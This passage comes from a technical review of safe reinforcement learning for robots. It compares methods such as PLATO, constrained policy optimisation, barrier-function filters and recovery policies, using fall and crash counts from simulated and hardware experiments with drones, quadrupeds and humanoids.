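Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO on a simulated drone in a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and in a forest at 2 metres per second. The learner used either laser rangefinders or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. They trained ten policies with each method, in rounds of two minutes of flying.

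PLATO crashed less than once per round on average, about as often as a planner that ignored the learner. DAgger crashed much more often once the learner had most of the control, although a carefully chosen schedule for β reduced the number of crashes. Before crashing, PLATO's final policies flew about as long as DAgger's or longer, and they reached that level sooner.

In another experiment, Kahn and colleagues moved the drone from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. By then DAgger's learner was in control, and it crashed many times because it had never seen a forest. PLATO still averaged less than one crash, because its planner departed further from the learner's commands when they became dangerous. The researchers compare this to a drone exploring a building, where a policy that worked on every earlier floor could fail at once on a floor with walls of a different colour.

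These results favour PLATO over DAgger wherever a crash is expensive, but they don't show that PLATO is safe enough for a real drone. A rate of one crash per round would mean 60 crashes in the two hours that the Minitaur needed to learn to walk. The actual rate was lower but not zero, and because the planner crashes even on its own, using it cannot prevent every crash during training.

### Whether this makes training safe

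PLATO achieves Kahn and colleagues' goal of never letting a partially trained policy choose the commands during training. Their theorem does not guarantee safety, because it limits the cost of the finished policy and not the number of crashes during training. The proof even requires a condition that conflicts with safety: λ must be large enough to keep the planner very close to the learner, but for safety the planner must be able to choose different commands. In practice, Kahn and colleagues raised λ from zero until the cost of the planner's flights began to increase.

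Safety during training then depends on the planner, which needs a usable model of the machine. Drones suit this method because standard physics describes them accurately and the air around them is simple to model. The tests with the rounded model are also encouraging, since rounding can change a number by a third. But a legged robot has to plan through foot contacts on a floor whose grip it doesn't know, so its model may be wrong about those contacts, which matter most.

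The planner also needs the full state. Motion capture can provide it in a hall, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some flight manoeuvres can't be learned in such a space. The full state is even harder to get in the crowd, because the planner would have to know where every person is and where they are about to go.

All the drone results come from simulation, where the researchers chose the errors in the model. A model of a real drone also has errors that nobody has thought of. The PR2 experiments used a real robot, but an arm among toys and bottles is far less fragile than a drone.

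Even with a perfect planner, the learned policy must eventually fly without it, which it has not done in any of the training so far. In the test flights by Zhang and colleagues, networks that had trained without a single crash flew the slightly heavier drone through an endless forest for an average of 34 seconds. This test was harder than the training, which had involved only one cylinder, and the rival methods lasted 11 seconds or less. But an endless forest offers few ways to end a flight other than hitting a tree, so the crashes had moved from the training to the first flights without the planner.

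An engineer could keep the planner running as a fallback during those first flights. This would work only where the planner still has the full state, so the first flight outside the hall would remain risky.

### Sharing control with an imperfect supervisor

Many robots have no good planner but have an older controller that works reasonably well. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) used such a controller as a supervisor. They sent the motors a weighted average of the supervisor's command and the learner's. The supervisor's weight started near 100% and fell in small steps. The learner also used rewards rather than only copying the supervisor, so it could become better than the supervisor.

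In Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task, a weak supervisor acting alone crashed 54 times in 300 attempts, while the blend of supervisor and learner crashed 23 times. In two other simulated tasks, where the supervisor was further from solving the task, the blend did little better than the supervisor.

Each reduction in the supervisor's weight suddenly changes the combined command wherever the supervisor and the learner disagree. To prevent this, a second network was trained in advance to keep the combined command the same at the lower weight, and was then swapped in. Without this step, performance dropped sharply once the supervisor's weight fell below 47%.

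Averaging the supervisor's and learner's actions can cause a collision. If the supervisor would pass a tree 10 degrees to the left and the learner 10 degrees to the right, an equal blend flies straight into it. PLATO avoids this because its planner penalizes collisions when it chooses a compromise between the two.

### Teachers that learned in a simulator

In recent work on walking robots, the teacher is often another neural network. It learns from rewards in a simulator, where it receives information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact shape of the ground. A student network then learns to give the same commands from ordinary sensor readings. As in the drone experiments, only the teacher has access to the full state. But this teacher learns by trial and error, so it needs no planner, and all its falls are simulated.

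In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), a student trained with a teacher's labels learned to cross rough ground in simulation. The same kind of network, trained with the same reward but no teacher, failed to learn even to balance.

A simulator also removes the main objection to DAgger. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the student controls a simulated humanoid while the teacher supplies the correct commands. The student estimates the hidden information from its last 100 observations. After this imitation stage, it continues learning from rewards with PPO.

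A teacher that sees the edge of every stair can stride down, but a student that can't see the edges needs to move more carefully. Researchers call this problem, in which the teacher's extra information makes it a poor example for the student, the imitation gap. *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Nal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it by training both networks at the same time on a simulated Digit, a humanoid with 20 motorised joints. At each step, the computer randomly picked either the teacher's command or the student's. The student's share rose from zero to 20%, and the teacher learned from the results of both, so it experienced what happens when a student with poorer information is partly in control.

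This use of the student's commands was new. In the first version of the method, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), the student learned only from the teacher's rollouts and never acted during training. The later experiments also showed that giving an incompetent student a larger share of control made learning unstable.

The joint training needed half as many simulated samples as training the teacher first and then the student, which saved about 12 hours of computing. Its students succeeded in 96% of simulated tests, compared with 94% for the two-stage method. Wu and colleagues claim only that their method needs fewer samples and less computing time, not that its final policy is better.

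They then put the student on a real Digit without any further training. It walked on at least a dozen kinds of terrain, including sand and wet grass, which it had not encountered in the simulator. It also crossed a whiteboard covered with poppy seeds, where the manufacturer's controller failed. According to Georgia Tech (2026), Wu had doubted that the policy could handle real rough ground, even though it had looked "not terrible, but not great" in simulation. The robot did better than its developers expected, which they learned only by testing it on real ground. The trials show that the policy can cross these surfaces, but the developers don't report how often it fell.

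## Simulated experiments that limit what the learner may try

When no planner or teacher can act in its place, the learner has to choose its own actions, and engineers can only limit what it tries. They can penalise it for dangerous behaviour, correct its commands before they reach the motors, or give control to another policy when danger is near. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in simulators.

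The results depend on which violations the researchers count. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, distinguish learning "safety" from learning "safely", and aim only to produce a finished policy that avoids risks. Their method trains two policies side by side, one of which ignores safety. At each step the computer picks one of the two at random, so about half the training commands come from the policy that ignores safety. Those commands are harmless in a simulator but could wreck a real robot.

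### Charging the learner for danger

The simplest charge is a fixed penalty, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The engineer has to guess a suitable price λ. Multiplier methods adjust it automatically. To keep the expected cost J_c within a budget d, the learner maximises

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

and after each round of rollouts the computer updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

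where η sets how fast the price moves. Zhang and colleagues start λ at zero so that the robot picks up skills quickly, which means that danger costs nothing at first.

Suppose the budget is 25. A fast gait earns a reward of 100 per rollout and costs 75, while a careful gait earns 60 and costs 15. The fast gait is the better choice until λ reaches two-thirds. If η is 0.001, each round with the fast gait raises λ by 0.05, so the robot runs at three times its budget for 14 rounds before it changes gait. The careful gait costs less than the budget, so λ then falls by 0.01 per round, and after four rounds the fast gait is the better choice again. From then on, the robot keeps using the dangerous fast gait in one round out of six, and its average cost is exactly 25.

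Real policies change more gradually, but they also swing back and forth. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared had difficulty finding a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit. One refinement, PID control, sets the penalty weight using the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess.

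Starting with a high penalty would shorten the dangerous period but would not prevent the first violations, because the learner usually has to collide to find out how heavily a collision is penalized.

### Limiting each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) puts the limit into each update instead. The computer uses the current policy's rollouts to estimate how a change of policy would affect the return and the cost. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

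The estimates come from states that the current policy visits, and the new policy will visit slightly different ones. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the estimates have the right value and slope at the current policy but are only approximations elsewhere. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest average effect that the new policy's choice of action has on the expected cost in any state. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the cost may exceed the budget by 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't be more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Making δ a hundred times smaller reduces the possible excess to 14, but it also makes the updates much smaller.

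Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always respects the budget if the first policy is already safe, as in ActSafe. They expected its steps to be too small in practice, so they used the approximate version, and they report that it enforced the limits in simulated locomotion tasks.

### What the benchmarks count

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests. Its simulated robots reach targets or push objects while avoiding hazards. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the extended version, Safety Gymnasium, which also has walking tasks with speed limits.

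In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor that runs on graphics processors and, at peak, simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety Gymnasium. They trained seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using ten random seeds and 500 million steps per run. A method counted as safe on a task if its finished policies had an average cost below 25. The table gives the results for six of the eight methods over the 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

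| Method | Treatment of danger | Safe at the end | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | fixed penalty | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| PPOLag | learned multiplier | 23 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| PPOPID | multiplier with PID control | 19 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| P3O | penalty that rises after violations | 17 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | limited change per update | 20 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

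The fixed penalty was safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest, so a penalty that works on one task may be wrong for another. The learned multiplier was the most reliable, but it seldom earned the highest reward.

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the total amount by which the policy exceeded the budget during training on the easiest tasks. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest total excess on seven of the eight tasks. PID control reduced the excess wherever either multiplier method exceeded the budget. In two tasks where the robot moves among hazards or boundaries, every method noticeably exceeded the budget, because the robot had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

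The difference between training and the finished policy was clearest for a humanoid that had to walk below a speed limit. All four finished policies respected the limit, but three of the four methods broke it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the budget itself. FOCOPS stayed within the budget, but its humanoid barely learned the task and moved too little to break the speed limit. A single real humanoid would need 87 days of continuous movement to complete as many training steps.

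Even this measure omits some violations, because any cost within the budget counts as zero. Other papers omit more. *SB-TRPO* averages costs over the last 50 rollouts. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the cost exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. For the Minitaur's 400 rollouts, that rule would exclude the first 120, when the policy was at its worst. These choices make sense for comparing finished policies, but they are little help in predicting what would happen to a robot that trained on hardware.

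### Correcting commands near a boundary

A common kind of safety filter corrects commands with the help of a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

so the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 2 per second, a robot 1 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 0.1 m, it may approach at only 0.2 m/s. A robot that always moves at the maximum permitted speed gets ever closer to the wall without touching it.

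*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the filter as making the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the condition. Suppose the robot is 0.1 m from the wall and the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s towards it and 0.5 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

How often the computer sends commands also matters. If it sent only one per second, a robot 1 m from the wall could start at 2 m/s, a speed it is allowed at that distance, and hit the wall half a second later. At 50 commands a second, it moves only 4 cm before the next check. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that for a simple moving point, the error from this delay disappears as the interval between commands shrinks. Their proof assumes that the point reaches any commanded velocity instantly. A humanoid can't stop in mid-stride,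 so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will stay clear of the wall.

### Removing the filter after training

Yang and colleagues wanted a policy that would stay safe without a filter. In simulated training, they filtered the policy's commands and also penalised it for needing the correction. The penalty is a weight times

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, and dh/dt is the rate of change that v would cause. The first term grows with the size of the violation, and the rest grows with the size of the correction, up to a maximum of 1. In the wall example, the speed towards the wall is 0.8 m/s too high. With the weight of 100 and the σ of 0.5 that they used in a navigation task, the policy loses about 172 points for this one proposal, although the filter prevents the collision. An actual collision costs 1 point in the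 same task.

The combination was tested on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random scenes.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than one that had trained without it. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous commands during training, so the policy never learned from their results to stop proposing them. A robot trained this way still needs the filter afterwards.

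The penalty accounts for nearly all of the finished policy's safety. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be chance, although the combination led more clearly, 91.7% to 87.6%, when random disturbances affected the motion. The filter helped mainly during training, when both versions that used it avoided safety violations. On hardware, that would be more valuable than its effect on the finished policy.

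Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, entirely in simulation. They ran the policies on the real robot without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter unreliable on hardware. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have made it walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the safety terms, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. The researchers report no success rates for the real robot. Because all the training took place in simulation, these trials don't test whether the filter would protect a robot during hardware training.

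*CAPSULE* (2026) does not need an exact model because it learns the physics from recorded data before training starts. In simulated tasks, its corrections substantially reduced violations compared with other methods, including multiplier methods, but did not eliminate them. The paper counts violations in ten test rollouts after each update, so the counts track the policy through training but exclude the rollouts it learned from.

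### Handing control to a recovery policy

A filter of this kind needs a formula for the safety margin, which is hard to write for a robot that works from camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the margin instead. They train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation, with later violations counting for less:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

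where c is 1 if state s violates the limit and 0 otherwise. The task policy proposes each action. If Q_risk is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead and tries to reduce the risk. SOOPER's fallback policy is available and safe before learning begins, but this recovery policy is itself a learner.

The discount γ determines how early the recovery policy takes over. If a violation is certain unless something changes, and the threshold is 0.3, the estimate passes the threshold 11 steps before the violation when γ is 0.9, but only one step before when γ is 0.5, which may be too late. If γ is too high, however, the critic marks so much of the space as risky that it can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

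The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the robot in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without this preparation. The method therefore still involves violations, but people can choose where and how most of them happen. A gentle bump is easier to stage than a humanoid's fall down a staircase.

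Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations over the whole of training. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Most of the other methods, including multiplier methods, had the same safety critic and the same recorded violations, so the advantage came from handing over control rather than from better information. On a real surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, over three training runs per method.

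A ratio can improve because the robot succeeds more often, even if it has just as many accidents. The separate counts show that the method was also among the safest in every simulated task. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the warning to call a human supervisor instead.

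If the task policy proposes a dangerous action and the recovery policy replaces it, the computer stores the result under the proposed action. This relabelling teaches the task policy that its proposal leads to an interruption, and without it the policy rarely completed the task. But the task policy learns with the recovery policy always correcting its mistakes, so it may depend on that protection after training, like the policy that trained with only a filter.

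### Learning to undo each attempt

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses a second policy to return the robot to its starting state. This reset policy runs after every attempt, and it can also interrupt one. Its value function estimates how well it could return the robot after a proposed action, and if the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot performs that action. The approach resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's test, in which a policy is safe if the robot can still return, but here the robot learns which actions are reversible.

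When the reset policy fails, a person has to step in. Eysenbach and colleagues counted these manual resets in simulations where an arm could knock a puck out of reach and a running robot could go over a cliff. With the puck, their method needed half as many manual resets to reach the same reward as resetting manually after each attempt. On the cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and also earned a higher final reward, because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. Allowing the reset policy several attempts before a person stepped in reduced manual resets further, but it also lowered the reward with the puck.

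The number of manual resets is only a rough measure of danger. Breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block off a table, and a hard fall that damages a joint is not counted if the robot still returns to its starting position.

Learning which actions to block, like learning a penalty, depends on earlier accidents. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot must visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state.

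### When caution stops learning

A higher threshold for the veto usually means fewer accidents. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. But when Eysenbach and colleagues trained several value functions and based the veto on the lowest estimate, the robot failed to solve the grid at higher thresholds. It failed even when they used the average estimate. The reset policy's value estimates can be too low for squares the robot hasn't visited. The veto then keeps the robot away from those squares, so the estimates never improve.

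Basing the decision on the highest estimate solved this problem but risked more accidents. In the larger simulated tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. With the puck, relying on a single value function was the worst option, because the robot failed to learn and still needed many manual resets. A badly calibrated veto can block useful actions and let dangerous ones through.

Multiplier methods can also be too cautious. Tomilin and colleagues found that in the hardest version of a task where a two-legged robot had to step between hazards, policies trained with a limit from the start used too little of their safety budget. Policies that first trained without a limit and then learned to respect one did better. In a simple arm task, however, training in this order left most of the methods over the limit. It is also unsuitable for real robots, because they would have to begin by training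 without a limit.

A restriction can speed up learning if it removes mostly useless actions. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (2018), Lundell, Krug and colleagues gave a seven-joint robot arm a ranking of tasks, with avoiding obstacles above reaching a target. The learner controlled only the movement that the higher-ranked tasks left free. Without the ranking, the arm hit an obstacle in four of ten simulated training runs. With obstacle avoidance ranked first, it hit nothing in ten runs, but it didn't learn to reach the target in any of them.

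Lundell and colleagues then added a rule that kept the arm's tip on a flat plane, which reduced the policy from 747 parameters to 98. All ten runs now succeeded, after an average of 84 rollouts, again without collisions. They also made the exploration noise much smaller, which may explain some of the improvement. To use such a rule, the engineer has to know where the obstacles are and choose a plane that contains a solution.

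Past successes can define the permitted region instead. *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) introduces SAVED, an algorithm that plans a short way ahead with a learned model. It rejects a plan if too many simulated runs break a limit, or if any run ends far from the states the robot passed through on earlier successful attempts. The region starts with a few demonstrations and grows with each success. A robot can therefore gradually improve on a clumsy demonstration, but it can't leave familiar states for longer than the planner looks ahead, even if doing so is safe and leads to a much better route.

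## Walking robots that learned on hardware

The number of falls is a natural but rough measure of how dangerous hardware training is for a walking robot, because a small quadruped that tips over and a humanoid that lands on its head both count as one fall.

### From the Aibo to training in minutes

The earliest experiments used robots that were hard to knock over. Kohl and Stone's Aibo had four short legs and started with a gait that already worked. Toddler, a small biped that Russ Tedrake and colleagues built in 2004, had wide curved feet and could walk down a gentle slope without using its motors. It learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes.

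Haarnoja and colleagues trained a Minitaur robot that had no gait to start from. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that the robot took about 160,000 control steps in about 400 rollouts, each with a maximum of 500 steps. The average rollout was therefore about 100 steps short of the maximum, so at least 80 of the 400 must have ended early. Some of these may have ended because the robot ran out of floor, not because it fell. In all, people had to reset the robot more than a hundred times.

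*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) trained a 7 kg Minitaur under a safety constraint, enforced by an automatically adjusted penalty. The robot learned to walk in several directions, so a program could always choose one that led back towards the middle of the training area. The robot fell much less often and needed no manual resets.

Training also became faster. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions a robot that learned to walk and turn from five minutes of data, but still calls safety a bottleneck for real-world training. In 2022, the Unitree A1, a more complex quadruped, learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, indoors and outdoors. That year, a system called DayDreamer also trained an A1 to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour.

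Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, reduced the time to about eight minutes. Their robot was the HoneyBadger, a 12 kg quadruped with 12 motorised joints. It fell between 15 and 43 times per run, or about two to five times a minute, and a person had to step in after every fall. The policy could move each joint only within a limited range around its standing position. A filter smoothed the commands, because the jittery movements of early training put the robot at risk and made its speed estimates less accurate.

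In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues also gave the robot a ready-made trot. The feet lifted in a rhythm set by a formula, and the policy learned only how far to shift each foot from that pattern. The robot never fell during training, but its top speed was about 0.75 metres per second, compared with 1.5 for a policy that set the joint positions itself. The trot made training safer by ruling out the more aggressive gaits that the other policy could learn.

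### A recovery policy that takes over before a fall

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, divided control between a learner and a recovery policy. Unlike the recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues, this one was finished before the learner started, so it is a fallback policy in the same sense as SOOPER's. Control switches between the two as follows:

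1. The learner acts until the robot enters a "safety trigger set" of states that are close to a fall but still recoverable. For the A1, this means a body height outside 0.2 to 0.3 metres, a tilt of more than 15 degrees, or too much sideways or rolling speed.
2. The recovery policy takes over and tries to bring the robot to a stable standstill.
3. A simplified physics model predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the learner took over again. The learner regains control only if the robot would stay out of the trigger set.

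Suppose the robot tilts by 16 degrees and the recovery policy brings it back to 14. The recovery policy keeps control if the learner's next commands are predicted to tilt the robot to 17 degrees. Without this prediction, control might keep switching between the two policies at the 15-degree limit. The learner also loses one point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acts, which discourages it from entering the trigger set.

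The learner sets quantities such as the stepping frequency and where to place the feet, and an MPC controller calculates the motor torques. This design probably prevents many falls by itself, because the MPC controller can already make the robot walk.

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on four tasks with a simulated 24 kg quadruped. It reduced falls by an average of 48.6% compared with the other methods they tested, with similar or better rewards. The robot still fell in 335 of 13,600 rollouts when walking with its feet close together, and in about 980 when balancing on two legs.

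Yang and colleagues then trained a real A1, which weighs 12.7 kg, on three tasks. They list the times on their project website. Total time includes the robot's unassisted walks back to the starting position but not battery changes.

| Task | Starting policy | Training data | Total time | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | untrained | 45 min | 94 min | 0 |
| Catwalk | untrained | 29 min | 87 min | 0 |
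| Balancing on two legs | trained in simulation | 28 min | 115 min | fewer than 5 |

The paper's summary reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes. That figure covers only the two-leg task, and the robot was collecting training data for only 28 of those minutes. Even four falls in 28 minutes, or one every seven minutes, is a much lower rate than the HoneyBadger's. However, the robots and tasks were different, and the HoneyBadger had no MPC controller to keep it walking.

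The first two tasks together produced 74 minutes of training data without a fall. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to 2.4 falls per hour. The three tasks also provide little evidence about a longer training run or rougher ground.

The hardware tests left out the prediction step because the computer couldn't do the calculation fast enough. Instead, the recovery policy acted for one second each time. In simulation, removing the prediction raised the number of falls in the catwalk task from 335 to 551, close to the 603 falls of the earlier method by Thananjeyan and colleagues. The real A1's good record is therefore evidence for the trigger set and the recovery controller, but not for the full switching rule.

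A low number of falls can also mean that the learner was seldom in control. In the two-leg task, the recovery policy handled 82.5% of the steps at first and still 67.5% at the end. In the energy task, the recovery policy's share fell from 20% to almost zero, which is much better evidence that the learner had become competent. The earlier method also avoided falls at the start of the catwalk task, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method.

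Yang and colleagues did not include the other methods in their hardware results, so there is no hardware equivalent of the 48.6%. With most of those methods, the robot fell before it could collect the ten rollouts needed for one update, while the earlier recovery method was so cautious that it needed many more steps to learn. Before training, they adjusted the trigger set on the real A1 using a random policy, and the reported falls cover only the training itself. When they made the trigger set too loose, the recovery policy sometimes took over too late to place the feet properly.

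### Why humanoids are harder

The real A1 fell only when it had to balance on two legs, and a humanoid has to do that all the time. A humanoid is tall, its feet cover a small area, and it has to lift one foot to take a step. An untrained policy may not keep it upright long enough to learn anything about walking.

A humanoid also falls harder. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kg and that one uncontrolled fall can wreck expensive sensors and motors. A 35 kg robot that is 1.3 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 220 joules when it falls. The same calculation gives about 9 joules for the 3.4 kg, 0.56-metre humanoid that Hu and colleagues trained.

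Researchers have therefore started with small humanoids. In *Towards Real Robot Learning in the Wild*, Bloesch, Humplik and colleagues (2022) trained a small biped to walk directly on hardware with little human help. They believed this was the first time a biped with a neural network policy had learned to walk this way. The robot calculated its rewards from its own sensors, and two robots in different places shared their data.

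Hu and colleagues protected the humanoid with a second robot, an arm connected to its shoulders by four elastic ropes. The arm moved sideways with the humanoid as it walked on the treadmill. If the humanoid tilted too far or pulled hard on the ropes, the arm lifted and reset it, so no one had to catch it. The arm also sank by 2 cm over 50,000 control steps, so that the humanoid gradually had to carry its own weight.

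The humanoid started with a policy trained in simulation, and 20 minutes of hardware training doubled its walking speed. To keep the changes small, the learner adjusted only a short list of numbers describing the kind of physics the network should expect. In a second task, the humanoid hung from the arm, where it could not fall in the usual sense, and learned from scratch in 15 minutes to swing itself back and forth.

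The height of the arm affected both safety and learning. When the arm stayed high throughout, the reward rose quickly, but the humanoid came to rely on the support and did badly once the arm was lower. When the arm was low from the start, the humanoid fell often and learned more slowly. Hu and colleagues mainly report rewards, body tilt and rope forces, not a total number of falls. Their results show that ropes can make training practical for a light robot, but not how often it would have fallen without them. They suggest using an industrial arm or an overhead crane for full-size humanoids, which their arm could not lift.

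### STRIDE

Shorter training would also reduce the number of falls. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) introduced a method that teaches humanoids to walk with 12 to 14 minutes of data. They have tested it only in simulation, on models of the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and plan to train the physical robots later.

The method is meant for robots that can't measure their own speed. An inertial sensor measures acceleration, so the computer calculates a goal acceleration g that would bring the robot to the commanded speed. The main reward is

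r = a(2g − a) / a_max²

where a is the measured acceleration and a_max is 0.75 m/s². Both a and g are smoothed over time, because the body speeds up and slows down within every step. If g is 0.5, a robot that accelerates at exactly 0.5 earns about 0.44 and a robot that stands still earns nothing. A robot that accelerates at 0.25 in the wrong direction loses about 0.56. A second reward is for holding the target speed once the robot has reached it.

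Two other changes make learning faster. The motor controllers use high gains to keep the joints stiff, so the legs follow the policy's commands closely and each action has a more predictable effect. The learner also mirrors the data from a step to the left to infer what the matching step to the right would have done, so the robot doesn't need to try both.

The table gives the average number of falls in 83 minutes' worth of simulated training.

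| Training | G1: runs that learned to walk | G1: falls | T1: runs that learned to walk | T1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 2 of 2 | 443 | 2 of 2 | 437 |
| Without mirrored data | 2 of 2 | 646 | 2 of 2 | 583 |
| With low gains | 4 of 4 | 689 | 2 of 2 | 2,567 |
| With low gains, without mirrored data | 4 of 7 | 1,942 | 1 of 3 | 3,250 |

Together, the two changes reduced falls by 81%. Two runs per robot are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large and appears on both humanoids. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk. Bohlinger and Peters also tried a ready-made rhythm for the feet, like the one that prevented falls on the four-legged HoneyBadger, but it hardly changed the number of falls on the humanoids.

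Even with STRIDE, the humanoid fell about 440 times in roughly 13 minutes, once every 1.8 seconds. If each reset took 30 seconds on hardware, resets alone would take more than three and a half hours, and the robot would have to withstand all 440 falls. Stiff joints might also pass more of each impact to the gears, but the experiment did not measure this.

The simulated inertial sensor had no errors. A real one also measures gravity, so an error of 0.3 degrees in the estimated tilt looks like an acceleration of about 0.05 m/s². Over a 12-second rollout, this would produce a speed error of 0.6 m/s, which is more than the commanded speed of 0.5 m/s. Bohlinger and Peters expect such errors to build up on real robots.

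### Learning to fall

If a humanoid has to fall hundreds of times to learn to walk, each fall needs to do less damage. Meng and colleagues trained two networks to run alongside the G1's walking policy. The first uses body tilt and joint movement to predict when a fall has become unavoidable. The second then takes control and was trained to land the robot with as little damage as possible. Its training penalty for contact forces weighted the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as the torso.

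In simulation, the landing policy reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% and the peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with leaving the walking policy in control. Damping mode is a more useful comparison. It is a common response to a fall, and it lets the joints give way but resist fast movement. The landing policy's peak contact force was 59% lower than with damping. Collisions involving the head, hands or other protected parts fell from 56% to 0.7%.

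They also pushed a real G1, tripped it while it was running at 3 metres per second, and made it step off a 30 cm platform. The peak impulse, measured over a tenth of a second, was 22.1% lower than with damping. A similar measure fell by 18% in simulation, so the two results agree. But impulse is a different quantity from peak force, so the hardware tests don't directly confirm the larger reduction in peak force. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

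Other robots have learned different ways to land. Strauch, Müller and colleagues (*Robot Crash Course*, 2025) trained a 16.2 kg biped to fall softly into a pose chosen in advance. They tested ten target poses on a single robot by pushing it over with a stick, and it kept working with no noticeable damage. Shi, Lyu and Wang (*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) found that a G1 learned to brace itself with its arms bent into a triangle. When they instead rewarded it directly for using its arms, it pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

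These experiments did not test protection for a robot that was still learning to walk. When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking policy with a different gait, the landing policy still worked, but they had to retrain the fall predictor. A learner's gait can change after every update, so the predictor might become unreliable during training. Each false alarm would also make the robot drop to the ground. In simulation, the predictor misclassified 0.06% of stable states. At 50 predictions a second, that would be one false alarm every 33 seconds on average if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster in unsteady moments, however, and there were no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot.

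### Deciding whether to stop or fall

Switching off a walking humanoid makes it collapse, so even an emergency stop needs a policy. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trains a stopping policy for the G1, along with two networks that estimate whether the robot can still stop without falling. None of the three needs information about the robot's task, which could make them more suitable for a learner whose gait keeps changing. In simulation, the policy stopped the robot safely in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from recorded human movements not used in training.

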